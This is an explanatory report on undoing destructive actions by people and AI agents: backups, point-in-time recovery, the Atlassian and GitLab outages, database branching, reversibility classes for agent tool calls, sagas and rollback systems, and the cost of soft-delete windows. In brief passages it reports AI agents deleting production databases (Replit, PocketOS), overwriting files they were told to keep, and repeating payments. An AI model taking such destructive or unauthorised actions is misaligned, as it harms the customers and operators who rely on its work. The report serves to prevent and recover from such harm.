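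The period of lost data is usually much shorter than the time recovery takes. If an agent drops a table but leaves the server intact, the log is complete, and an administrator can stop the replay seconds before the command. If the agent destroys the whole disk, any log not yet archived is lost too. A quiet database could take hours to fill a 16 MB log file, so PostgreSQL has a timer that closes the file early so it can be archived, and its developers consider a setting of about a minute reasonable. Platforms that stream the log continuously can lose less. In either case, the rebuilt database also lacks legitimate work done after the chosen moment, which somebody has to merge back in.

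### Atlassian's 14-day recovery

The formula leaves out the work of fitting recovered data back into a running service. That work can take a long time, as Atlassian, maker of the project tracker Jira and the document tool Confluence, learned in April 2022.

Atlassian had built the features of an older add-on, Insight, into one of its own products and wanted to remove the old version from customers' sites. A site contains all the Atlassian products a customer uses. According to the review that Atlassian (2022) published later that month, the team requesting the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the add-on. The deletion API accepted either kind and gave no warning about whether it would delete a site or an add-on.

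Several checks missed the error. Reviewers checked which API the script called, but not the identifiers. A trial in staging could not have caught the error because those identifiers did not exist there. A first live run on 30 sites went well because its list dated from before the mix-up. The next run began at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes.

Atlassian's deletion script had a reversible mode. In a post written during the outage and quoted by TechRadar (2022), its chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, explained that the script could either mark data for deletion, which was normal practice and allowed recovery, or "permanently delete" data that compliance rules required the company to remove. Staff ran the script in the wrong mode and with the wrong list. The later review lists the miscommunication and the missing warning as the two problems,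 but not the mode. That omission is odd, because if staff had used the recoverable mode, Atlassian could presumably have reversed the deletions without using a backup.

The first customer complained at 07:46, while the script was still running. Atlassian's monitoring had raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and staff did not connect the complaint to the script until 08:53.

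Atlassian's backups worked. It kept 30 days of them and could restore any single data store to a chosen moment. For most customers it chose a point five minutes before the deletion, and it used the same point for all of a customer's main databases to keep them consistent. Atlassian reports that nobody lost more than five minutes of data. Meeting that limit took further recovery for 57 customers restored early on, because staff had retrieved their backups by hand and restored some databases to an earlier point. An audit found the discrepancy, and Atlassian recovered the missing data, but it was still helping those customers apply it when the review came out.

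The company met its one-hour recovery point target but missed its recovery time target. The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April.

The delay arose because each of Atlassian's databases holds many customers' records. Rolling a whole database back would have undone the work of customers who had lost nothing, so staff had to extract the deleted customers' records from the backups and insert them into databases that others were using. Atlassian regularly did this for single customers who had deleted their own data, and it could also restore every customer into a new, empty environment. But it had no automated way to put hundreds of sites, each with several products, back into a live environment.

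Atlassian first created a new site for each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, but other systems and third-party add-ons had stored the old ones. Staff therefore had to remap large amounts of data, in a process of about 70 mostly sequential steps. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* reported that Viswanath said during the outage that each batch had 60 customers and each customer took four to five days. Atlassian eventually cut the time for a batch to about 48 hours, but at that rate the whole job would still have taken three weeks.

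On 9 April, Atlassian's engineers proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers. This removed more than half the steps, let much of the rest run in parallel and cut the time to restore a site to about 12 hours. Atlassian restored 112 sites by the old method and the other 771 by the new one, between 14 and 17 April. The new method was close to an improvised undelete. A platform that keeps a deleted resource's identifier and connections during the reversal window would not have to improvise one, which is a good argument for soft deletion even where the backups are excellent.

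The script had also deleted site administrators' contact details, so Atlassian didn't know whom to call. Customers couldn't file an ordinary support ticket, because the form required the address of a working site. More than 450 support engineers helped check the restored sites.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites and promised soft deletion across all its systems. In a progress report later in 2022, Atlassian said it had reduced the number of services able to delete sites and had set up a way to recover customers' contact details. Its next report announced a control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, during which administrators could ask for it back. By then, Atlassian had also rehearsed a severe outage on paper, and it planned to practise restoring many artificial sites at once, with larger exercises every quarter. These reports describe the delay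 and the practice restores as plans, so they don't show how quickly Atlassian could repeat the recovery.

### Backups that exist but do not restore

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had the opposite problem in 2017, with one main database to restore and almost nothing to restore it from. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer was repairing replication, the process that keeps a second server's copy of the database up to date. The repair required emptying the data folder on the second server, but the engineer emptied the one on the main server by mistake. They stopped within a second or two, after deleting about 300 GB.

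On paper, GitLab had several ways back:

- A program exported the database to AWS storage every day. The storage was empty, because the program was a version too old for the database and had been failing. It sent warnings by email, which the receiving mail server rejected.
- The cloud host could take disk snapshots. GitLab had not switched them on for its database servers, since it assumed that the other backups were enough.
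- The second server normally held a live copy, but engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.
- A daily snapshot supplied the staging environment with realistic data. The latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old.

GitLab restored its database from an extra staging snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours before the deletion, to test something else. It lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts from the hours in between, but not the projects' code, which it stored separately.

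Copying the snapshot back took around 18 hours because staging ran on cheap disks that delivered about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the 500 GB database in the earlier example would take about 18.5 hours to copy instead of 42 minutes. The staging process also strips out webhooks, the automatic messages GitLab sends to other services, so GitLab had to recover them from a separate copy.

GitLab was not archiving its log, so point-in-time recovery was impossible. The missing archive had also helped cause the accident. Replication had failed because the main server discarded log files before the second server had read them. With no archive to fetch the files from, the engineers had to rebuild the second server by hand.

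GitLab found that nobody had tested the backups because nobody had been responsible for doing so. It then moved to hourly snapshots, began work on automated restore tests and planned to appoint an owner for data durability. It focused on recovery rather than on forbidding dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command would prevent only one of many ways to lose data. The same reasoning applies to agents, which can cause the same damage through many different commands.

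Google's engineers distinguish backups, which an application can load again, from archives, which only preserve data, and they recommend practising restores instead of counting backups. They advise running these tests automatically and continuously, because a restore that worked last month may since have broken. In their view, only an actual restore proves that recent data is recoverable. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* also advises customers to test restores, and to judge each test by whether the data is correct, how much is missing and how long the restore took.

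Google also recommends several layers of protection, since any of them can fail. Soft deletion lets people undo mistakes they notice fairly soon. Backups cover damage that soft deletion missed or that people discovered after the soft-deleted data was purged. Automated checks look for missing or contradictory data, so staff can find problems while good copies still exist. Replication does not count as a backup, because a mistaken deletion normally reaches every replica before anyone can stop it.

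The checks matter because some damage goes unnoticed at first. In a study of 19 recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved small-scale corruption or deletion that staff discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. By then they may need to restore different records to different moments and reconcile them with everything that has changed since. When Google's engineers wrote the chapter, they called point-in-time recovery across many kinds of database, at Google's scale and speed, "a chimera". They compromised by taking quick local snapshots every few hours and keeping them for a few days, and by making cheaper copies every two days and keeping those for longer.

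When Gmail lost a significant amount of mail in February 2011, Google staff restored it from tape. They had simulated such a loss many times, so they could estimate how long the work would take, and they recovered more than 99% of the data within that time. Even so, the engineers describe four days without access as perhaps too long for users and suggest starting with a limit of 24 hours. PocketOS waited about three days for its full data, and some Atlassian customers waited two weeks. A rule that only required data to survive would have counted both recoveries as successes.

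In the other case, an automated program deleted the wrong files. In February 2012 Google Music introduced a faster program for removing tracks that users had deleted. Because of a timing error, it also removed about 600,000 tracks that users had not deleted, affecting 21,000 people. Google found out a month later, when a user complained. Staff recalled more than 5,000 backup tapes by truck and restored 436,223 tracks in just under a week. The other 161,000 or so had been removed before they were backed up. Google restored most of these from the shop's originals and instructed users' devices to upload the rest again.

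Backups taken at intervals miss data that is created and deleted between them, and agents could often lose data this way because they can create and delete it within minutes. A continuous log closes this gap for databases. Google's engineers also suggest an alarm for when deletions across a whole service far exceed their normal rate, for instance at ten times the 95th percentile. Such an alarm might have alerted Atlassian before its script finished.

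### Snapshots and branches for agents

Newer database services shorten recovery by using copy-on-write, which avoids copying the data. A snapshot starts as a set of references to existing blocks of data. When the database later changes a block, it writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. A branch is a writable snapshot, so it behaves like a separate database but takes up extra space only for its own changes.

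Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, sells point-in-time recovery to the makers of coding agents. *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) describes an app-building service that takes a snapshot after every change its agent makes and records which version of the app the snapshot belongs to. If the user wants an earlier version, the service looks up the matching snapshot and has Neon restore it by redirecting the production branch to that older state. Restoring the code alone often fails because an agent tends to change the database's structure along with the program, and the old program may then query columns that no longer exist.

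Replit, whose agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in 2025, offers a version of point-in-time recovery. Its checkpoints save the code, the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. The database part runs on Neon, which typically keeps up to seven days of history. Brewster and Chávez explain in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* that Replit also separates development databases from production ones, so an agent can make mistakes on a copy that no customer depends on.

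In a demonstration with a 1,254 GB database, Neon creates a branch from just before a failure and moves the application to it in less than a second. Copying that much data at 200 MB per second would take an hour and three quarters. According to Neon's documentation, restoring a production database in place typically takes a few seconds and briefly drops open connections. These are the company's own figures, but they are believable because Neon doesn't have to copy the data, so the size of the database hardly affects the restore time.

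Others use branches mainly to keep agents apart. FN2, a software company that runs 20 to 50 agents at once on a busy day, gives each line of work its own database. Creating one takes 283 milliseconds, according to FN2's *A Disposable Postgres for Ephemeral Dev Environments in 300 ms*. *DBLab 4.0* (Tsechoev, 2025) presents an open-source tool for the same purpose. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its own system for running virtual machines, and a researcher there writes that the main frustration behind it was slow disk snapshots on AWS. Cognition wanted to copy, suspend and roll back an agent's entire machine, including its files and databases.

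Ordinary copies don't suit this way of working. *BranchBench* (2026), a test of how well databases support branching by agents, rejects full exports because every branch stores the same data again, which quickly takes up too much storage. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database without duplicating its data, but only on certain file systems and with strict limits on what else may use the database during cloning.

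Fast branches also make partial recovery easier. If an agent drops one table while customers keep placing orders, an administrator can open a branch from just before the drop and copy the table back without touching the newer orders, as Neon suggests. This would have saved Atlassian some of the copying, but its staff would still have had to do the slower work of fitting one customer's records back into shared databases and reconnecting everything that referred to them.

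Branches share storage with the original database, so a fault or deletion in that storage can destroy the database and its history together. Google's layers are meant to address this weakness. Google's engineers add that copy-on-write snapshots compete with live data for space and save less of it the faster the data changes. A platform therefore still needs a copy on separate storage, and restoring from that copy again requires slow copying and replaying.

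Providers also keep the history for a limited time, and customers can often choose how long. Neon keeps up to 30 days on one of its paid plans. Databricks lets customers of its Lakebase database service choose any period from 30 days down to zero, and choosing zero leaves the same gap as it does in Google's object storage.

Restoring a database in place is itself a destructive action. According to Neon's documentation, a restore overwrites every database on the branch and does not merge old data with new. An agent that tried to correct a small error this way could wipe out a day of orders. Neon's restore command can keep the replaced state under another name, and Databricks avoids the problem by always restoring to a new branch while the original keeps running. The Databricks approach is the safer default for a platform that lets agents restore databases themselves, because a mistaken restore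 leaves only an unwanted branch.

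## Which agent actions can be undone, and at what loss

Soft deletion and point-in-time recovery work only if the platform still has an earlier state to restore. Agents also send emails, pay bills, publish pages and change who can log in, and much of that work leaves no such state. How much a reversal window could protect customers therefore depends on what agents do as well as how platforms store data.

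### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by what reversing them would take. It applies the classes to tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
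| Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A further action, at a limited and knowable cost, that leads to a state the user accepts | Creating a database table, which the agent can drop again | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
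| Irreversible | Nothing works | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever wants to undo the change must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of the agent's actions may supply the record without giving the customer the ability to restore the earlier state.

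By this standard the PocketOS deletion was hard to recover, because Railway had the data but Crane could not restore it without Railway's staff. A restore button would have changed that if Crane had used it before the loss affected outsiders such as Saturday's drivers. Waghmare and Sufi also count any action that affects access or availability as hard to recover. Deleting a live database might therefore still count as hard to recover however long the platform lets users restore it, because restoring the data does not undo the hours of lost service.

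A tool's class can depend on the request. A tool that runs database commands can read a table or erase it, so the classifier, the program that applies the scheme, assumes the worst the tool can do and lowers the class only if the request matches a narrowly defined form on a list. It treats any unfamiliar tool as irreversible. An operator can also make some actions restorable by saving the earlier state before each call. If the save fails, the action returns to the more severe class. A reversal window does much the same for every customer, because the platform keeps the copy. Neither method makes a disclosure reversible, because restoring the earlier state doesn't erase what the recipient learned.

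### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' tool calls, meaning single requests from an agent to a tool, are irreversible. The company sampled 998,481 calls and had Claude judge each one from its context. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi rate the tools themselves, and class 115 of the 536 in their registry (21.5%) as irreversible. They class another 39 as hard to recover, 18 as compensable, 31 as restorable and 333 as without effect. The tools come from 20 MCP servers.

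The registry figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it, while Anthropic's figure counts calls. If a mail service offers nine tools for reading and one for sending, 10% of its tools are irreversible. But when an agent reads 99 messages for every one it sends, only 1% of its calls are irreversible. Programming accounts for nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample, and a session with hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times.

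Even a small share of irreversible calls can add up. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would take at least one irreversible action with probability 1 − 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 55%. In practice, irreversible calls are concentrated in certain kinds of work. A coding agent may make thousands of calls without one, while a customer-service agent may end every task by sending an email that can't be unsent.

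Both sets of labels are uncertain. Claude judged each call in isolation, and Anthropic's method did not separate tests from real work. Claude presumably also couldn't see whether a platform kept backups, which determines whether a deletion can be undone.

The registry's labels are drafts that AI helped to write. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had proposed, and settled on a rating for 148. Sufi's rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher (harder to undo) for 67, and was lower for six. The sample included all 31 tools in the restorable class, and Sufi rated all but one of them harder to undo. A co-author's AI-assisted review can't show which label is right, but this one suggests that people who look closely at an action labeled reversible tend to find some obstacle to undoing it.

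MCP has its own, simpler labels, which let a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive or in contact with the outside world. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these into their classes, the result differed from the registry for 118 of 481 comparable tools. The MCP labels can't show what a compensating step would cost, who may restore an item or how long an action stays reversible. An agent about to call a tool like Railway's volumeDelete could learn from them that the call is destructive, but not whether anyone could undo it.

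A replay of old runs gives little support to the hope that reversibility classes would let agents work undisturbed where mistakes are easy to undo and ask for approval only elsewhere. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where different policies would have made the agent ask. Over 1,209 harmless runs, their policy would have required 1,904 requests, and a crude rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required 1,895. Saving file contents in advance removed only one request from these runs. Their policy did stop all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while the crude rule stopped 18. But their policy stopped the extra 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, which has little to do with whether an action can be undone.

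### Undoing a mistake without undoing later work

Restoring an earlier state becomes risky once somebody has built on the mistaken one. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that an agent had edited and a simulated colleague had sometimes edited afterwards. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's change, and the outcome was the same on all four versions of the test file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
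|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No restore; colleague's work kept | Agent's change removed; colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | No restore; colleague's work kept | No restore; colleague's work kept |

If a colleague edits a file after an agent has changed it, restoring the whole file to the version saved before the agent's change also erases the colleague's work. A three-way merge can remove only the agent's change, because it compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. If the agent and the colleague changed the same line, a person has to decide what to keep.

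After an agent saved a commit (a recorded version of the project), Git's documented undo normally restored everything the researchers measured. But if the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and lost Git's record of the merge in progress. If a colleague had since added another commit, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's.

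In the database tests, which used the small database program SQLite, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's work by dropping the table, which also deleted the colleague's row. Afterwards the database looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have missed the loss. Changed values were easier to undo. The researchers saved the old value and used a reverse update that ran only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked even after someone had changed a different row, and did nothing if someone had changed the same one.

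Even closing a browser tab can't always be undone without loss. In tests, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page itself had saved the draft to the computer after every keystroke, the draft came back in all three. The browsers ran under different test set-ups, so the comparison doesn't show that Safari itself is worse.

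Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and ran them on small local examples with one change at a time. The cases don't show how often a real undo fails, but they suggest that overwriting is a harder case for a reversibility requirement than deletion. If nobody can write to a volume while the platform holds it for deletion, restoring it normally destroys nothing. An overwritten file stays in use, so restoring the old version in place can erase later work. This is another reason to restore into a separate copy, as Databricks does. Deletions can cause the same problem if a replacement goes into service. PocketOS ran on an old backup for a weekend, and any bookings its customers entered there would have been missing from the database that Railway recovered on Monday.

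### Compensating actions

When there is nothing left to restore, the customer can sometimes take a compensating action, which offsets the earlier action without bringing back the exact former state. Examples include cancelling a hotel booking and refunding a payment.

The standard way to organise such actions is the saga, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. A database can treat several changes as a single transaction that takes effect completely or not at all, but it may have to lock other users out of the data in the meantime. That is impractical for work that lasts hours or involves several companies. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, explain how a saga avoids the problem. It splits the work into steps *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub>, …, *T*<sub>n</sub>, each of which takes effect at once, and pairs every step with a compensating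 action *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>, …, *C*<sub>n</sub>. If step *T*<sub>j</sub> fails, the system runs

*C*<sub>j−1</sub>, *C*<sub>j−2</sub>, …, *C*<sub>1</sub>.

It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

In their example, an agent planning a trip from San Francisco books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If no flight home is available, it cancels the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight to Berlin, in that order. If the cancellation fees are $60, $20, nothing and $150, the saga ends with no bookings and a loss of $230. If the traveller could instead fly home a day earlier, changing only the Cologne hotel might cost $60, so the agent should look for a smaller change before cancelling everything.

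A compensating action can also expire. Hotels set cancellation deadlines, and a fee may rise overnight from nothing to the full price. Chang and Geng therefore have their system store confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation policies and deadlines outside the model's working text, so the agent can't lose them. Sagas have another problem that logging can't fix. Each step takes effect immediately, so other people see the half-finished work. A hotel may turn away a guest because the agent has booked a room that it cancels an hour later.

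*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines what an agent loses when the user changes the instructions halfway through. The loss is what it takes to compensate for earlier actions plus the work thrown away. Under the paper's assumptions, both grow the further back the agent goes, so it loses least by resuming just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an agent following this rule did about as well as one that started again from scratch, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

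They also argue that no planner, however good, can compensate for an action already taken without some loss. This is true almost by definition, since they define a compensable action as one without an exact inverse. Their more useful, practical conclusion is that the remaining remedy is to change the tools, by adding ways to cancel, making actions reversible by default or leaving irreversible steps until last. They class deleting unique data that has no backup as irreversible. If a platform adds a reversal window, such deletions can be undone while the window is open, without any change to the agent.

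The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because outsiders have received the content. Each label suits some messages, since a correction repairs most of the harm from a wrong meeting time but almost none from a leaked salary list. A rule based only on which tool the agent used can't distinguish these cases, so treating sent email as irreversible is the safer default.

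### Rollback systems built for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting an agent act first and having the user check the result, arguing that people judge outcomes more easily than code. Every action then needs an undo, either supplied by the developer or written by the language model. For databases, GoEX can instead hold a transaction open until the user accepts it, which guarantees a clean reversal but may keep other users waiting. If the model writes the undo, it is tested on a small imitation of the database inside a container, an isolated environment. The model also creates that imitation, so one misunderstanding could make both the undo and its test wrong.

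For email, GoEX falls back on limiting the damage an agent can do, for example by letting it read messages but not send them. The system can call outside services such as Slack, but Patil and colleagues do not report how often its undo works.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, not on bookings. In one, an accident slows traffic near the airport at 1 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver called Pat to the airport at 1:05, although Pat had already picked up two guests there. An agent can't compensate for an action it has lost track of, and SagaLLM's permanent log addresses that problem. The measured gain is less clear, because Chang and Geng credit only SagaLLM with handling the accident correctly but also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. The evidence is a few worked schedules from March 2025, with no count of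 successful reversals.

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built agents that repair failing cloud systems. The system sets a checkpoint before each attempted repair and measures the service's condition afterward. If the repair has made it worse, an undo agent reverses the recorded commands, starting with the latest, and the repair agent tries something else. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, reports that the system succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The review separates this result from those for agents already in production, which all come from the companies that built the agents.

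A different approach is to look for the way back before acting. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a person write down which tool reverses which, under what conditions and with what loss. When an agent proposes a change, POLAR assembles a sequence *π* of reversing steps and scores each step *u* between 0 and 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*), taken over every *u* in *π*.

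POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score falls below 0.80. For example, if the curator gives a cancellation a loss weight of 0.25, the cancellation scores at most 0.75, so POLAR blocks the original booking.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. With the airline, four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two that had scored best without POLAR lost 0.07 and 0.12. With the shop, five of six did worse. One likely reason is that customers often want something final, such as an exchange, and an agent that refuses every step it can't adequately undo can't serve them. The score measures completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

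The clearest gains come from rewinding an agent's own workspace. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves checkpoints of both the agent's context, which is the text its model works from, and its project folder. An agent that gets stuck picks a checkpoint and returns to it with a note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 62.2% to 87.8% with rewinding. Of 50 runs that had already failed, agents completed 30% when they could rewind and 8% when they simply continued.

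In one of these tasks, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately broken test files that it was supposed to preserve. An agent without the rewind made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Another started from scratch, which recovered the files but discarded the repairs it had finished. AgentRewind went back to the moment before the program ran, which kept both the original files and the repairs. Agents that rewound only their context completed 43.9% of tasks, fewer than agents with no rewind, because the files still held the changes from the abandoned attempt.

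*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's notes should survive a rollback only if they are still true afterward. The agent would keep "this setting overwrites its source" but drop "the file is fixed", because the rollback undoes the fix. This method raised average success on long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points over other approaches.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace. An email sent after the checkpoint stays sent, and the agent may send another if its notes don't mention the first. Agents can also repeat actions without a rewind. In *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, they did so when they received no confirmation of the first attempt. The main results come from two small Llama models, so stronger agents may do this less often, but even one repeated payment matters.

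*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) outlines a way to combine snapshots with compensating actions. Every request made for a task, on any system, would carry that task's identifier. To abandon the task, the software coordinating the agents would look up every change made under that identifier, then restore snapshots on systems that keep versions and run compensating actions on those that don't. This would work only if platforms recorded the identifier. It is unsettled how much to undo at once, and how to remove one agent's changes without affecting those of another agent working on the same data.

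SagaLLM, STRATUS, POLAR and AgentRewind were all tested in simulations or sandboxes, without real customers. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and calls rollback the rarest capability. Commercial products do exist, such as the security company Rubrik's rewind function, which uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Rubrik's head of AI, Devvret Rishi, warned in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

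### A deleted record, an email and a refund

Many tasks mix these kinds of action. Suppose a shop's agent confuses two customers with similar names. At 14:00 it deletes the wrong woman's record, at 14:01 it emails her that her account is closed, and at 14:02 it refunds the €80 she paid for her last order. Staff notice at 16:00. The shop's database host lets the shop undo deletions for 48 hours.

| Action | What the reversal window restores | What staff can still do | What remains |
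|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the record | The record as it stood at 14:00 | Restore it themselves | Two hours in which she could not use her account |
| Sending the email | Nothing | Send a correction | She has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| Issuing the refund | Nothing | Ask her to pay again | Any payment fees, and the €80 if she refuses |

The window fully reverses one of the three actions but doesn't cover the other two. A compensating action for the refund needs the customer's cooperation, which the shop has just made less likely. Extending the same duty to the email and payment providers would add little, because even with perfect records of both transactions, they couldn't undo the customer's having read the message or received the money.

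The restored record is also out of date. It dates from 14:00, two minutes before the refund, so it shows that she paid the full €80 for her order but not that the shop refunded her. If she now returns the goods, an agent that checks only this record could refund her again. Before they let any agent back into the account, staff need to compare the record with the payment provider's log and add the refund. They also need to add anything else that happened between the deletion and the restore, such as a complaint she sent at 15:00 that the system could not attach to any customer.

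A delay before the action would protect the shop better. Holding outgoing emails and refunds for three hours would let staff cancel both at 16:00, restore the record and leave the customer with nothing worse than a failed login. This adds a timer to Zhai and colleagues' advice to leave irreversible steps until last. Customers would notice the delay, though, whereas people who delete a record seldom notice that the platform still has it. Every genuine refund would take three hours longer, and a password-reset email that arrived three hours late would be useless.

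## Storage cost and the length of the window

Customers may never notice that a platform still holds what they deleted, but the data takes up space and somebody pays for it. Once deletions settle into a steady rate, the cost is easy to estimate. If a customer deletes or overwrites *D* gigabytes a day, the window lasts *W* days and storage costs *p* per gigabyte per month, the window adds

*C* = *D* × *W* × *p*

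to each month's bill. The product *D* × *W* is the amount of deleted data the platform holds at any one time. A firm that deletes 100 GB a day under a seven-day window always has 700 GB awaiting purge, which costs $16.10 a month at $0.023 per GB-month.

*Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) applies the same formula to a larger customer of Google's object storage. The customer deletes 100,000 GB over a month, pays $0.02 per GB-month and keeps the default seven-day window, so soft deletion costs it $459.96. That adds 2.3% to its storage bill, because it stores 1,000,000 GB in all. Noer and Roth, who both work at Google, write that many customers pay only a few percentage points more. They don't publish the data behind that estimate, and they concede that buckets full of short-lived data can cost far more.

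### Current prices

The price depends mostly on the kind of storage. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists ordinary object storage in a single region at about $0.020 per GB-month. Filebase's *AWS S3 Pricing in 2026* gives $0.023 for AWS's equivalent in Northern Virginia, and AWS's *Amazon S3* lists $0.0265 for storage designed for analytical tables. Disks attached to running servers cost several times more. On 30 November 2026, AWS announced new disk types that charge for the data stored instead of the size reserved. Control Cloud's *re:Invent 2026 on the AWS bill* lists the cheaper one at $0.08 per GB-month for the first 500 GB and $0.06 after that. Storadera, a small provider, is at the low end and has charged €7.95 per terabyte since August, according to its chief executive's announcement (Kannisto 2026, *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing*).

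| Kind of storage | Price per GB-month | Monthly cost of a seven-day window, with 100 GB deleted a day |
|---|---|---|
| Storadera object storage | €0.008 | €5.57 |
| Google object storage, one region | $0.020 | $14.00 |
| AWS object storage, Northern Virginia | $0.023 | $16.10 |
| AWS table storage, Oregon | $0.0265 | $18.55 |
| AWS disk (gp3a) | $0.08, then $0.06 | $52.00 |

Customers rarely delete whole disks, so keeping deleted disks costs less than the last row might suggest. A full 1,000 GB disk of that type costs $70 a month. Keeping it after a deletion would cost about $4.60 for 48 hours, or about $69 for 30 days.

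Colder storage classes are cheap to keep data in but expensive to read from. Google also bills each cold class for a minimum period, even if the customer removes the data sooner, which can limit how much a platform saves by moving deleted data there. At Google's list prices, keeping 1,000 GB for one window would cost the following, before any fees for moving or reading the data.

| Window | Standard | Nearline (30-day minimum) | Coldline (90-day minimum) | Archive (365-day minimum) |
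|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $4.60 | $9.86 | $11.83 | $14.40 |
| 30 days | $19.73 | $9.86 | $11.83 | $14.40 |
| 90 days | $59.18 | $29.59 | $11.83 | $14.40 |

Ordinary storage is cheapest for keeping deleted data for a week, and cold storage becomes cheaper only after about 15 days. A platform that owns its drives has no minimum storage charges. It could move deleted data from solid-state drives to slower hard drives, and Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* shows how much that might save. However, hard drives are sold out through 2027.

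### Why turnover matters more than size

A reversal window adds nothing to the cost of storing a 100 TB archive from which nobody deletes anything, but it can add a lot to the cost of a much smaller system that keeps replacing its data. If an object is stored for *ℓ* days before being deleted, a window of *W* days multiplies its storage cost by 1 + *W*/*ℓ*. With a seven-day window, an object deleted after a year costs 2% more to store, and one deleted after a month costs 23% more. An object deleted after an hour costs 169 times as much, because the customer pays for that hour and for the 168 hours in the window.

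Logs and temporary files account for most of the cost of storing deleted data. A firm that writes 100 GB of logs a day and deletes them after 30 days has 3,000 GB of live logs, and a seven-day window adds another 700 GB. The deleted logs are probably the data it would miss least.

Overwriting can be even more expensive, depending on how the platform stores changes. When customers turn on versioning in S3, AWS keeps every version as a complete object and charges for each, so changing one line of a 10 GB file adds another 10 GB. Databases usually store changes in smaller pieces. Snowflake, which hosts databases for analysis, charges for history based on how much of a table has changed, according to its *Storage Costs for Time Travel and Fail-safe*. But it stores tables in blocks and rewrites a whole block when any row in it changes, so small edits scattered across many blocks can make it keep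 old copies of most of a table.

Snowflake's *Data storage considerations* gives an extreme example of a 200 GB table in which every row changes 20 times a day, producing 4 TB of old data daily. The customer can return to any moment in the past day (Time Travel), and Snowflake itself can recover data for seven days after that (Fail-safe). The old data kept over both periods totals 32 TB, 160 times the size of the live table.

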